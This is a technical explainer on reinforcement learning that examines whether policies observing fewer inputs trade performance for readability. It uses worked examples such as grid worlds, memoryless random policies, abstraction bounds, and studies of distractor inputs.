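# Performance and explainability in reinforcement learning, and why policies that observe less can be easier to read

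## Policies, observations and what it means to understand an agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Researchers have used it to play Go and Atari games, to control robots, and to plan treatment for sepsis and diabetes. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that turns the information the agent has at a given moment into an action. In deep reinforcement learning that rule is a neural network, often with thousands or millions of parameters, and people cannot tell by reading them why the agent brakes or injects insulin at a particular moment.

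Designers can get a rule that people can read by giving the agent less information to act on, or by forcing the rule into a simple form, such as a short series of yes-or-no questions. Many researchers expect either step to reduce performance. Whether it does depends on details that are hard to state without some technical terms.

### Four squares and a goal

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a small world of four squares in a row, with a goal on the third. A robot can try to move east or west. Nine times in ten it moves as intended, and otherwise it moves the opposite way. If a wall at either end of the row blocks the move, the robot stays where it is. The state is everything about the environment that matters for what happens next. In this world, the state is only the number of the robot's square, because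 the route the robot took to get there doesn't affect where its next move will lead.

An observation is the part or summary of the state that the agent receives as input. If the robot has a sensor that reports the square number, the observation is the same as the state, and the problem is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a function *T(s, a, s′)* that gives the probability of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a function *R(s, a)* that gives the expected reward. Under the obvious policy, the robot moves east from squares 1 and 2 and west from square 4.

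Kaelbling and colleagues study a version without the position sensor, where the agent has only a light that comes on at the goal. Squares 1, 2 and 4 then all produce the same observation. Adding a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one in each situation makes the model a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the MDP as the special case in which the observation reveals the state.

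To compare policies one needs a score. The usual one is the return, the total reward of an episode with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k}$$

Here *r* is the reward at each step and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Because the return depends partly on chance, the agent tries to maximise its expected value, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_0]$, where π is the policy. Researchers usually mean this expected return when they speak of a policy's performance. If the robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and γ is 0.9, arriving on the first move gives a return of 1 and arriving on the third gives 0.81. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the discounted sum also equals the total reward an agent would expect if every step carried a chance of 1 − γ that the run stopped there.

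In the corridor, a robot with the position sensor needs about 1.6 moves on average to reach the goal from a random empty square. Without the sensor or any memory, the best fixed response to "no light" is to go east, but the robot then gets stuck on square 4 until a slip moves it back, which raises the average to about 4.5 moves. Choosing the direction at random before each move, with east chosen a little over three-quarters of the time, lowers the average to about 2.9. Memory can also help, because after two attempts to go east with no light, the robot is on square 4 with probability 0.736 and should turn round.

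A policy that depends only on the current observation is memoryless. Such policies are crude, but policies that also use past observations are hard to optimize. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) notes that finding the best policy for a POMDP is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory.

Much of the literature uses "state" loosely for whatever the agent receives. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe an insulin-dosing system whose "state" includes glucose readings, diet, exercise and weight. Strictly speaking, these are observations, because many other things in the patient's body affect tomorrow's blood sugar. Most real problems are already POMDPs before any inputs are removed.

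### One rule in several forms

Suppose the robot has its position sensor again. A decision tree can express the best policy with a single test, going east if the square number is below 3 and west otherwise. A linear rule can express the same policy with a weighted sum, subtracting the square number from 3 and going east if the result is positive. A neural network passes the number through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer, and ends with a score for each action. A modest network with two layers of 64 units has more than 4,000 parameters. All three can choose the same action on every square, but they differ in what a person can learn by inspecting them.

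A slightly richer case is Cart-Pole, a standard test problem in which a cart must move left or right to keep a pole upright. The policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and the velocity of its tip. Rudin and colleagues reproduce a small decision-tree policy for this task and note that a plot of the tree immediately shows that the policy treats left and right differently, although the problem is symmetric. Someone with only the network's parameters could easily miss this difference.

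A readable policy is one whose own rule a person can follow. The alternative is to keep an opaque policy and explain it post hoc with a separate method. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, counts 54 works whose policies are understandable by their form and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque policy. Decision trees appear in both groups. A surrogate tree that replaces the network and chooses the actions is itself a readable policy, and researchers can measure its return directly. If the tree is only used to explain a network that still chooses the actions, the explanation's accuracy depends on its fidelity, meaning how closely the tree's actions match the network's. A tree that agrees with the network on 95% of steps gives a wrong account of the other 5%, and those may be the steps somebody wanted explained.

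### What the reader of a policy must be able to do

"Interpretability" has no settled definition. Puiutta and Veith (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list several conflicting definitions and propose their own, which requires that explanations ultimately let non-expert users predict what a model will do. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers claimed interpretability without defining it, and broke it into parts. The most useful part here is simulatability, which strictly means that a person can hold the entire model in mind at once. In practice, it means that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.

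Lipton noticed that understanding a model covers two abilities, following a single decision and grasping the whole rule. In a decision tree, a reader can follow a single decision by tracing one path from the top to an action, but needs every path to grasp the whole rule. In a tree ten questions deep, a path has at most ten questions, yet there can be 1,024 paths. An engineer who wants to know why a robot hit a wall may need only one path, while an inspector who has to rule out collisions in general needs them all. With a linear rule, following one decision takes almost as much work as grasping the whole rule, because every decision uses every weight. If the rule is a sum over 200 inputs, both are tedious.

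No type of policy is guaranteed to be readable. Lipton argues that a deep enough tree or a long enough list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts decision trees as simulatable only if their depth is limited. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) report that trees converted from trained policies often remain too complex for people to understand, so they prune the trees.

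Lipton was writing about supervised learning, where a model makes a single prediction. In reinforcement learning, a person may be able to work out every action a policy takes and still not foresee where a sequence of them leads, because that also depends on the environment. Rudin and colleagues list explanations that capture the longer-term consequences of actions among the field's open problems. Most measures of readability, such as counts of questions or weights, do not account for these consequences.

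### Where the trade-off claim comes from

Puiutta and Veith's survey gives the standard statement of the trade-off in reinforcement learning. They write that models become more opaque as they become more powerful and flexible, and call this a performance-transparency trade-off. They support the claim with a schematic curve, adopted from earlier work by Martens and colleagues, and citations to literature on machine learning in general. They made no measurements of their own. They also observe that post hoc methods greatly outnumber policies built to be simple, and infer that simplifying a complex model must be easier than constructing a simple one. This is weak evidence, since researchers may use post hoc methods merely because the networks already exist.

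The reviewed cases don't fit the trade-off curve neatly. In a car-racing simulator, a neural policy set faster lap times than a policy in the form of a short program, but the program steered more smoothly, coped better with noise and blocked sensors, and did better on unfamiliar tracks. Evidence on explainability was even more limited. Only five of the thirteen selected methods had been evaluated for whether non-expert users found the explanations useful or satisfying.

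Later papers state the claim more strongly. *BASIL* (2025) presents a method for evolving compact rule-based policies as a way around a "fundamental trade-off" that it says has long held the field back. *Integrating Fairness and Explainability in a Multiple Instance Reinforcement Learning System* (Hinkenhuis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) goes further, asserting a fundamental trade-off for any predictive modelling technique. The assertion directly follows a definition cited to Puiutta and Veith but has no source of its own. The paper's experiments, on predicting which students will fail a course, set out to trade performance against fairness, so they do not test this claim. The paragraph after the assertion reports a study in which a policy that exposes its own selections matched the performance of a less transparent one, which is hard to reconcile with a trade-off that applies to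 every technique.

In 2021, Rudin and colleagues rejected the general claim, writing that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff between accuracy and interpretability". Their main argument is that people can find the faults in a model they understand, and that fixing those faults improves accuracy. They concede, however, that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially when a model becomes extremely small. Most of their evidence comes from supervised learning, and they are much more guarded about deep reinforcement learning. They knew of no general method there that gave both transparency and good performance, and they leave open the question of when an equally good readable policy exists at all. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) is more optimistic and calls the trade-off "not as rigid as initially perceived", because some linear and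 tree policies perform very well.

A narrower version of the claim is better supported. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which studies policies written as small programs, includes a theorem that deeper programs give stronger policies, while their length grows with depth. Its experiments stop at depth 4 because people struggle to understand large programs. These results cover a single family of policies at different sizes, so they don't show how the best small program compares with a neural network.

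Part of the quarrel goes away with one line of mathematics. If Π is the set of all policies the designers might consider and Π′ is the smaller set that a restriction leaves, then

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi'} J(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi)$$

Restricting what a policy observes can never raise the best achievable performance, but it may not lower it either. This inequality does not establish the size of any drop, or how close training gets to the best achievable performance with or without the restriction. Experiments measure the policies that training finds, so a restricted policy can outperform an unrestricted one without contradicting the inequality.

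### Restricting the input and restricting the rule

Let *x* stand for everything the designers could supply to the agent. A policy first reduces *x* to an observation φ(*x*) and then applies a rule *f*, so the action is *f*(φ(*x*)). Restricting observations changes φ by dropping inputs or making them coarser. The other kind of restriction limits *f*, for example to decision trees with at most three questions on any path.

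How much a policy observes is separate from how easy its structure is to follow. A neural network that receives only two numbers can still be hard to follow internally, though with so few inputs one can at least plot what it does. A decision tree can work from raw images, such as the 80-by-80-pixel Flappy Bird screens in one of the studies Puiutta and Veith review. A reader could follow every step of such a tree and learn very little, because the brightness of one pixel out of 6,400 means nothing to a person. Lipton treats decomposability as a separate requirement, under which each input and each step must have an intuitive meaning of its own.

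In practice the restrictions overlap. A tree at most three questions deep has at most seven questions, so if each question tests one input, the tree uses at most seven inputs, however many it receives. Shortening a tree in an experiment may therefore also restrict its inputs, and a drop in return alone isn't enough to tell which restriction caused it.

Information affects three things about a policy, and the corridor can illustrate all of them. One is the best achievable return. Hiding the square number lowers it for a memoryless robot, as the move counts showed. But replacing the number with a single bit that records whether the goal is to the east does not lower it, because the robot still needs only one action for each value of the bit.

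Observing less can also make training easier. Suppose a robot has a thermometer, but temperature has no effect on its task. The best achievable performance is the same with or without the thermometer, since a policy can ignore the reading. However, the learning algorithm has to discover from limited experience that the reading is irrelevant, and a run of chance successes in warm episodes could mislead it for a while. Removing the thermometer can then improve the policy that training produces. Rudin and colleagues ask whether simplifying the state space could make learning more efficient and also help people understand the decisions.

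The last is the length of the resulting rule. With the single bit, the policy is one question, while the same behaviour might take hundreds of questions with a raw camera image. Fewer inputs do not always mean a shorter rule, though. A robot that has lost its position sensor can recover some of the lost return by tracking its past moves and the chance that each one slipped, but this takes longer instructions than "go east if the square number is below 3".

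## What a policy loses when an observation is hidden

Hiding an input cannot raise the best achievable return, because every policy on the reduced input is also a policy on the full one. If *g* is a policy on the reduced input φ(*x*), then π(*x*) = *g*(φ(*x*)) is a policy on the full input *x* that chooses the same actions and so earns the same expected return.

The argument also holds when both policies are the same kind of rule, as long as rules of that kind can ignore an input. A decision tree can leave an input untested, and a linear rule or a neural network can give it zero weight. Both policies also need the same memory. If the full input is not the whole state, a policy that sees less but remembers its past observations can beat a memoryless policy that sees more. The argument applies only to the best possible policies, and in practice training with more inputs can still produce a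 worse policy.

### When hiding costs nothing

When an input is hidden, the agent must take the same action in all states it can no longer tell apart. This lowers the best return it can achieve unless some optimal policy already takes the same action in those states. States that the agent never reaches don't matter, since its action there has no effect on the return.

The condition needs to hold for only one optimal policy. Many problems have several, and an algorithm may find one that uses an input another ignores, so a trained policy's reaction to an input does not prove that the agent needs it. The condition also concerns actions, not values. The agent can safely confuse two states with very different expected returns if the same action is best in both.

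### A grid of four cells

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a small world to test whether training algorithms can find small decision trees. The world is small enough that one can check all this by hand, calculating the value of each policy without any training.

Four cells form a square, and the agent starts in any of them with equal probability. It can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The bottom-right cell is the goal. Once the agent is there, it stays and receives a reward of 1 on every step. The reward on all other steps is 0. The discount factor is 0.99.

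An agent at the goal collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …, which is 100. Each move needed to get there multiplies this by 0.99, so the two cells next to the goal are worth 99 and the top-left cell is worth 98.01. With full information the average over the four starting cells is

$$\frac{100 + 99 + 99 + 98.01}{4} \approx 99.00$$

If the designers hide the vertical coordinate, the agent observes only its column. It can reach the goal by a shortest route from every cell by going right from the left column and down from the right column. If they hide the horizontal coordinate instead, the agent can go right from the bottom row and down from the top row. The average is 99.00 in both cases.

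The first of these two rules moves the agent right from the top-left cell and the second moves it down, and both moves begin a shortest route to the goal. A policy that goes right from the top-left cell and down from the top-right cell is optimal, but an agent that knows only its row cannot follow it. Someone who saw only this policy might wrongly conclude that the horizontal coordinate was essential.

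Either coordinate can be hidden without harm, but only if the policy can still observe the other. With both hidden, all four cells look the same. The cell to the left of the goal requires a move right and the cell above the goal requires a move down, so no optimal policy takes the same action everywhere. Designers who find that each input can be removed on its own without harm therefore can't infer that removing all of them would be harmless.

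An agent that observes neither coordinate and always moves right gets 100 if it starts at the goal and 99 if it starts to the left of it. From the top row, it ends up pushing against the right-hand wall forever and gets nothing. The average is 199/4, or 49.75. Always moving down gives the same average, and always moving left or up gives 25.

Tossing a fair coin between right and down works far better. From the cell to the left of the goal, half the tosses take the agent to the goal and half waste a move, so the value *V* of that cell satisfies

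$$V = 0.99\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100 + \tfrac{1}{2}V\right), \qquad V = \frac{49.5}{0.505} \approx 98.02$$

The cell above the goal has the same value by symmetry. From the top-left cell, both moves lead to a neighbour of the goal, so its value is 0.99 × 98.02, or 97.04. The average is 98.27. Kohler and colleagues' equations for the coin toss give 98.51 instead, because they let the agent reach the goal directly from the top-left cell on half the tosses, although the two cells are not neighbours.

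| What the agent receives | Rule | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | Any shortest route | 99.00 |
| Column only | Right from the left column, down from the right column | 99.00 |
| Row only | Right from the bottom row, down from the top row | 99.00 |
| Neither | Coin toss between right and down | 98.27 |
| Neither | Always right | 49.75 |

The coin toss loses less than 1% of the value partly because, with a discount factor of 0.99, a wasted move reduces the value only slightly. With a discount factor of 0.5, the same calculation gives a value of 1.125 with full information, 0.917 for the coin toss and 0.75 for always moving right. The coin toss then loses 18.5%, although the agent is missing the same information.

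### Why the best memoryless policy may be random

An MDP always has an optimal policy that assigns one fixed action to each state. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) shows that this guarantee can fail when just two states look alike. The paper's example has two states, two actions and a single observation. In each state, one action earns *R* and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action earns −*R* and leaves the agent where it is. The rewarding action is different in the two states.

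An agent that sees the state earns *R* on every step. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns *R* at most once, because it then moves to the state where that action is wrong and loses *R* on every later step. An agent that chooses its action by coin toss averages zero. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are 10 for the agent that sees the state, −8 at best for the fixed action, and 0 for the coin toss.

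Singh and colleagues conclude that confusing two states can cause an arbitrarily large loss, because *R* has no upper limit. The absolute loss does grow with *R*, but so does the sighted agent's return, so the loss relative to that return stays the same. That relative loss is still large, since a return of −8 is close to the worst possible return of −10.

*Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay, 2015) describes a maze in which the agent senses only the walls around its own cell. Two cells look identical but require opposite moves, and any fixed choice traps the agent in a loop that never reaches the reward, so it has to choose between east and west at random. Kaelbling (1996) mentions a similar case in which an agent is looking for a printer and every deterministic memoryless policy takes infinitely many steps on average. Randomness helps in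 both cases because the agent eventually takes the right action instead of repeating the same mistake.

Montúfar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much randomness an optimal memoryless policy needs. The limit depends on the number of actions and on how many observations are ambiguous, meaning that more than one state can produce them. It doesn't depend on the rewards. If hiding an input makes only a few observations ambiguous, a mostly deterministic policy can still be the best one available.

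In other cases the best response to an ambiguous observation is a compromise. Another of their examples has three actions and two states that look the same to the agent. Each of the first two actions earns a high reward in one state and a large penalty in the other. The third brings a moderate penalty in both but leads to higher rewards later. A cautious agent may do best with the third action, although an agent that could see the state would never choose it. A person who knows the state would think this action was a mistake, and the policy's rule alone would not explain it.

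Random policies are a problem for anyone who wants a readable rule, because even a reader who fully understands a short rule like "toss a coin between right and down" can't predict the next move. Kohler and colleagues call interpreting random policies an open problem and look only for deterministic trees. In the grid with both coordinates hidden, requiring a deterministic memoryless rule lowers the average value from 98.27 to 49.75, so nearly all of the loss comes from this requirement rather than from the missing information.

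### Why the best fixed rule is hard to find

The number of deterministic memoryless policies is finite. With |*A*| actions and |*O*| observations, there are |*A*|<sup>|*O*|</sup>. The grid with one visible coordinate has four actions and two observations, which gives 4², or 16 policies. A problem with four actions and 20 observations has more than a trillion.

In an MDP, an algorithm can improve the action in one state at a time, because a better action in one state never lowers the value of another. This guarantee is lost when the agent can't tell some states apart. Singh and colleagues construct a problem in which making an action more likely at one observation raises the value of a second observation and lowers the value of a third. Changing an action also changes how often the agent is in each of the states that share an observation, which can change the best response to that observation.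 Improving each choice separately can therefore produce a poor policy.

Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard. Vlassis, Littman and Barber (2011), in *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs*, list the problem of deciding whether any such policy reaches a given target as NP-complete. One can therefore check a proposed policy quickly by solving linear equations, but no known algorithm can find a good enough one efficiently in every case.

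Allowing random policies doesn't make the search easier. Vlassis and colleagues prove that finding the best random policy is NP-hard even when the agent receives no observations. The best fixed action for such an agent is trivial to find by trying each one. Symmetry makes the fair coin easy to guess in the four-cell grid, but a larger problem may have no such symmetry.

These results are about the worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies often do fairly well in partially observable problems, and that Loch and Singh found good ones with Sarsa(λ), a standard learning algorithm. Still, the hardness results make experiments harder to interpret. When a trained policy performs worse after the designers hide an input, some of the drop may come from the missing information and some from a search that got stuck, and the return alone doesn't show how much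 comes from each.

### A bound on the loss, and where it stops being useful

If no optimal policy meets the no-cost condition, one would like to know in advance how bad the loss can be. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, give a limit for states that are nearly interchangeable. Let *Q*\*(*s*, *a*) be the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally from then on. Their method merges states only if these values differ by at most ε for every action. It then builds a smaller MDP whose states are the merged groups, with rewards and transitions averaged over the members of each group. The optimal policy of the smaller MDP, here called π<sub>φ</sub>, goes back into the original problem. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every starting state

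$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi_\varphi}(s) \;\le\; \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where *V*\* is the optimal value and *V* with a policy as superscript is the value under that policy. The best policy on the merged states has an expected return at least as high as that of π<sub>φ</sub>, so the same limit applies to its loss.

The bound's denominator contains two factors of 1 − γ. The first arises because merging can shift values in the smaller MDP by up to ε/(1 − γ), and the second because the agent may then repeat a slightly wrong choice on every step. The bound is 0 when ε is 0. But no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the bound rules nothing out once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2.

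| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Bound on the loss when ε = 0.01 | ε at which the bound becomes empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 200 | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 0.0005 |

The bound is informative for short-sighted agents. At a discount factor γ of 0.99, however, which Kohler and colleagues describe as a standard choice, values can reach 100, and the bound rules out a total loss only if the values of merged states agree to within 0.005, or one part in 20,000. Abel and colleagues prove a similar bound for merging states with similar rewards and transitions, which has (1 − γ)³ in the denominator and also grows with the number of states.

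In the four-cell grid, the bound is far larger than the actual loss. Hiding the vertical coordinate merges the goal with the cell above it. Moving left is worth 100 at the goal, where it has no effect, and 97.03 in the cell above, so ε must be at least 2.97. The bound then allows a loss of about 59,400, although the largest possible loss is 100 and the best rule that uses only the column loses nothing.

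Part of the reason is that the bound compares values, while the no-loss condition requires only a shared best action. The two cells in the left column have different values, but moving right is best in both. Averaging can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose the two cells in the right column get equal weight. In the smaller MDP, moving up and moving down from that column are then equally good, because both keep the agent in the column and earn an average of ½. An optimal policy for the smaller MDP may therefore go up, and an agent that starts above the goal will never reach it. A policy with no loss exists here, but solving the smaller MDP may not find it.

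### Memory as a substitute for an observation

An agent can make up for some hidden information by remembering what it has seen and done. In the grid with both coordinates hidden, one bit of memory is enough to beat the coin. The agent moves right, then down, and keeps alternating. It reaches the goal in one move from the bottom-left cell and in two from either top cell, so the average is

$$\frac{100 + 99 + 98.01 + 98.01}{4} \approx 98.76$$

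This recovers about two-thirds of what the coin toss loses compared with full information. No policy can recover the rest without a coordinate, because its first move can be right for only one of the goal's two neighbours. In the two-state example of Singh and colleagues, alternating between the actions loses *R* at most once and earns *R* on every later step. With *R* = 1 and γ = 0.9, the return is at least 8, compared with 0 for the coin toss and 10 for an agent that sees the state.

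Memory usually makes a policy longer to state. A policy with *k* memory states has to specify an action and the next memory state for every pair of observation and memory state. With 20 observations, a memoryless deterministic policy is a table of 20 actions. Adding one bit of memory doubles the table to 40 entries, each containing an action and a next memory state. With four actions, this raises the number of possible tables from about 10¹² to about 10³⁶. A reader who knows only the current observation also can no longer tell what the agent will do, because the action depends on the memory state too, and that depends on what happened before.

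In deep reinforcement learning, the memory is often a long vector that a recurrent neural network updates at every step, and its numbers have no assigned meaning. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, turn such networks into diagrams that a person can inspect. Following an earlier method by Koul and others, they train two small networks to compress the memory vector and the observation into codes whose entries are −1, 0 or 1. They insert these networks into the policy, run it, and record which code follows which. The result is a finite-state machine in which each memory state has one action and arrows show which observations lead to which next state.

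A standard algorithm can reduce such a machine to the smallest one that behaves identically. Danesh and colleagues found that this made the policies harder to understand, because it merged situations that a person would consider unrelated. They instead kept the large machine and collapsed any run of states without a branch into a single arrow. This left only the decision points, where the next state depends on the observation. They then tried removing branches one at a time, leaving each out if the score stayed within a set tolerance.

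| Task | States before pruning | Decision points before | Score before | States after pruning | Decision points after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 7 | 6 | 500 | 4 | 2 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 12 | 9 | −77.1 | 4 | 2 | −80.7 |
| Bowling (Atari) | 630 | 5 | 60 | 546 | 0 | 60 |
| Lunar Lander | 1,426 | 195 | 180.4 | 1,387 | 184 | 172.2 |

The pruned Cart-Pole machine is easy to follow. It mostly switches between a state that pushes left and one that pushes right, depending on the pole's velocity and angle. The machine for Acrobot, in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upwards, is similar.

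The policies for all seven Atari games ended up with no decision points. The versions that Danesh and colleagues used run the same way every time, so agents that remembered their place in a sequence of moves scored just as well without seeing the screen. Each resulting policy is a list of hundreds of moves with no branches to follow, but reading the list doesn't explain why the moves work.

Pruning can also test whether a policy can ignore some information without performing worse. The original Pong policy chose between several routines based on tiny differences in the ball's position, which came from slightly different starting positions in odd and even rounds. With only one routine left after pruning, the policy still scored the maximum of 21, so the original network had been reacting to information that an equally good policy could ignore.

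Danesh and colleagues show how complicated a policy with memory can become. They judged readability by the size of the machines and by trying to describe them. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft under varying conditions, the machine still had 184 decision points after pruning. The researchers could explain individual decisions but found it difficult to describe the whole policy concisely. Reducing the machine to its smallest form left 41 states, but the score fell to 165. The scores don't show how much return memory can recover, because the researchers did not hide inputs from their agents or train memoryless agents for comparison.

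## How extra observations can make training worse

Hiding an input can't raise the best achievable return, but an agent that observes less sometimes learns a better policy because training data is limited. Any finite dataset contains chance patterns that make useless inputs look useful. An input can also be reliable throughout training but become unreliable when the policy is put into use. More data reduces the harm from chance patterns, but it may not help with an input that becomes unreliable only after training.

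### Fitting weights to noise

We can calculate the harm from useless inputs exactly in least squares, the standard way to fit a linear formula to data. Suppose an outcome is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ², and an analyst picks the weights that give the smallest squared error on *n* examples. If the inputs are irrelevant, the true weights are all zero, but the fitted weights will not be, because in any sample some inputs happen to rise and fall with the noise.

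Take a single irrelevant input *x* with variance 1, and call the noise ε. The fitted weight is Σ*x*ε / Σ*x*², and for given inputs its variance is σ²/Σ*x*². If the input has a normal distribution, the average of 1/Σ*x*² over many samples is 1/(*n* − 2). The fitted formula's expected squared error on a new case, beyond the error that the noise makes unavoidable, is therefore σ²/(*n* − 2). With *d* inputs a matrix takes the place of Σ*x*². Each diagonal entry of its inverse averages 1/(*n* − *d* − 1), and adding up the *d* entries gives

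$$\text{excess error} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}$$

as long as *n* is greater than *d* + 1. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration*, prove the general version. The true weights do not appear in the formula, so it applies equally when some of the inputs matter.

With 100 examples, five inputs give an excess error of 5/94, or about 5% of the noise variance. Fifty inputs give 50/49, or about 102%, which is 19 times as much. If only the original five matter, the other 45 only add error. Always predicting the average outcome would even be more accurate than using all 50 inputs whenever the variance that the inputs truly explain is below 1.02 times the noise variance. With 50 inputs, it takes 991 examples to match the excess error that five inputs give with 100.

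Some inputs are worth dropping even though they carry information. Suppose the analyst keeps five of the 50, and let *B* be the variance of the part of the outcome that only the dropped inputs could predict. Sudjianto and Burakov show that dropping them lowers the expected error exactly when *B* is less than 45σ²/(*n* − 51). The table gives all errors as multiples of σ², and its second column assumes that only the five kept inputs matter.

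| Examples | Excess error with 5 inputs | Excess error with 50 inputs | Dropping 45 inputs helps if *B* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.093 | 5.56 | 5.00 |
| 100 | 0.053 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.0050 | 0.053 | 0.047 |
| 10,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0050 | 0.0045 |

With 100 examples, the analyst would predict better without the 45 inputs even if they carried almost as much signal as there is noise. With 10,000 examples, they are worth keeping unless they carry almost no signal. The calculation assumes that the analyst decides which inputs to keep before looking at the data. Picking the five that fit best in the same 100 examples would let chance patterns affect the predictions again.

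*Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (2019) describes normally distributed inputs as almost the easiest case, so the formula isn't too pessimistic just because real inputs rarely have a normal distribution. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations with small samples, inputs with frequent extreme values produced larger errors than the formula predicts.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

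Least-squares temporal-difference learning is a reinforcement learning algorithm that estimates the value of a state as a weighted sum of features. It fits the weights so that each state's value matches the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a discount factor of 0, it predicts only the immediate reward, which is ordinary least-squares regression. *Predictive State Temporal Difference Learning* (2010) and *A Dantzig Selector Approach to Temporal Difference Learning* (2012) both warn that the method tends to overfit when it has many features and few samples. The 2010 paper adds that using a small set of relevant features reduces this overfitting.

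The effect has the same direction in reinforcement learning, but the formula doesn't apply because it assumes independent examples with fixed right answers, which a learning agent doesn't have. Successive steps of an episode resemble each other, so 1,000 steps contain less information than 1,000 independent examples. The values the agent tries to match come partly from its own estimates, which change during training. The agent also collects data with its current policy, so a bad early policy leads to uninformative data later.

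An error in an estimated value matters only if it stops the agent from ranking the best action first. The agent may then repeat the mistake on every step, as in the four-cell grid, where always moving right left it pushing against a wall forever.

### Distractors in deep reinforcement learning

Liu, Cheng and Bogdan (2026) measured the effect of extra observations on neural-network policies in *Discovering What You Can Control*. They took six simulated control tasks in which the agent normally receives joint positions, velocities and similar readings, and added 6, 50 or 100 extra inputs. The agent's actions did not affect these inputs, and the inputs did not affect the movements or the reward, so the best achievable return was the same in every version. They trained each agent for 300,000 steps with SAC, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, and averaged the results over five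 runs. They tested three of the tasks with all three numbers of extra inputs.

| Task | Useful inputs | Return with no distractors | With 6 | With 50 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 24 | 785 | 857 | 902 | 414 |
| Cheetah | 17 | 472 | 508 | 113 | 63 |
| Reacher | 6 | 925 | 748 | 12 | 8 |

The reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, became almost useless with 50 distractors. The walker got worse only with 100. It scored higher with 6 and 50 distractors than with none, but this may be chance, since the five runs without distractors varied widely. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ratio of distractors to useful inputs predicts the drop in performance better than their number does. They repeated the 100-distractor test with another algorithm, TD3, and the distractors again lowered scores sharply, from 781 to 142 for the walker and from 425 to 67 for the cheetah.

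Least-squares estimation noise can't account for losses this large. With 50 distractors, the reacher has 56 inputs, and for 300,000 examples the formula gives an excess error below 0.02% of the noise variance. Part of the difference must come from the ways a learning agent departs from regression. The distractors were also more than random noise. Of the 50, 28 imitated real sensor readings in scale and smoothness, and six drifted upwards over the episode, as rewards often do. Liu and colleagues suggest that a large enough network could learn to ignore all of them, but that with limited training it gives too much weight to inputs that resemble the real state or the progress of the episode.

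An earlier paper, *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023), used purer noise, adding inputs that were fresh random numbers at every step. Agents trained for a million steps. When noise made up 90% of the inputs, TD3 still scored about 9,450 on HalfCheetah, a running task with 17 useful inputs. On Humanoid, which has 376 useful inputs, TD3 scored 817, while a variant that learns to disconnect noisy inputs scored 4,968. Both tasks had nine noise inputs for every useful one, but that meant 153 noise inputs on HalfCheetah and 3,384 on Humanoid, so the ratio alone doesn't determine the outcome. At 98% noise, neither SAC nor TD3 learned a decent policy on HalfCheetah or two other small tasks.

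Training on HalfCheetah still worked with 153 noise inputs, but 50 distractors ruined it in Liu and colleagues' study. The two studies used different versions of the cheetah task and different training lengths, but the kind of distractor probably matters too. When Grooten and colleagues drew the noise from the same range of values as the real readings, TD3's return on HalfCheetah fell further. Another of their tests suggests that the network's connections are part of the cause. They randomly cut 80% of the connections from the inputs before training and never restored them. On Humanoid with 90% noise, the reduced network did better than the full one, even though the cuts removed connections from useful inputs as often as from noise inputs.

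### The brake light

Some extra inputs carry information about the right action in the training data, and they can do more damage than the distractors in these experiments, which carry none.

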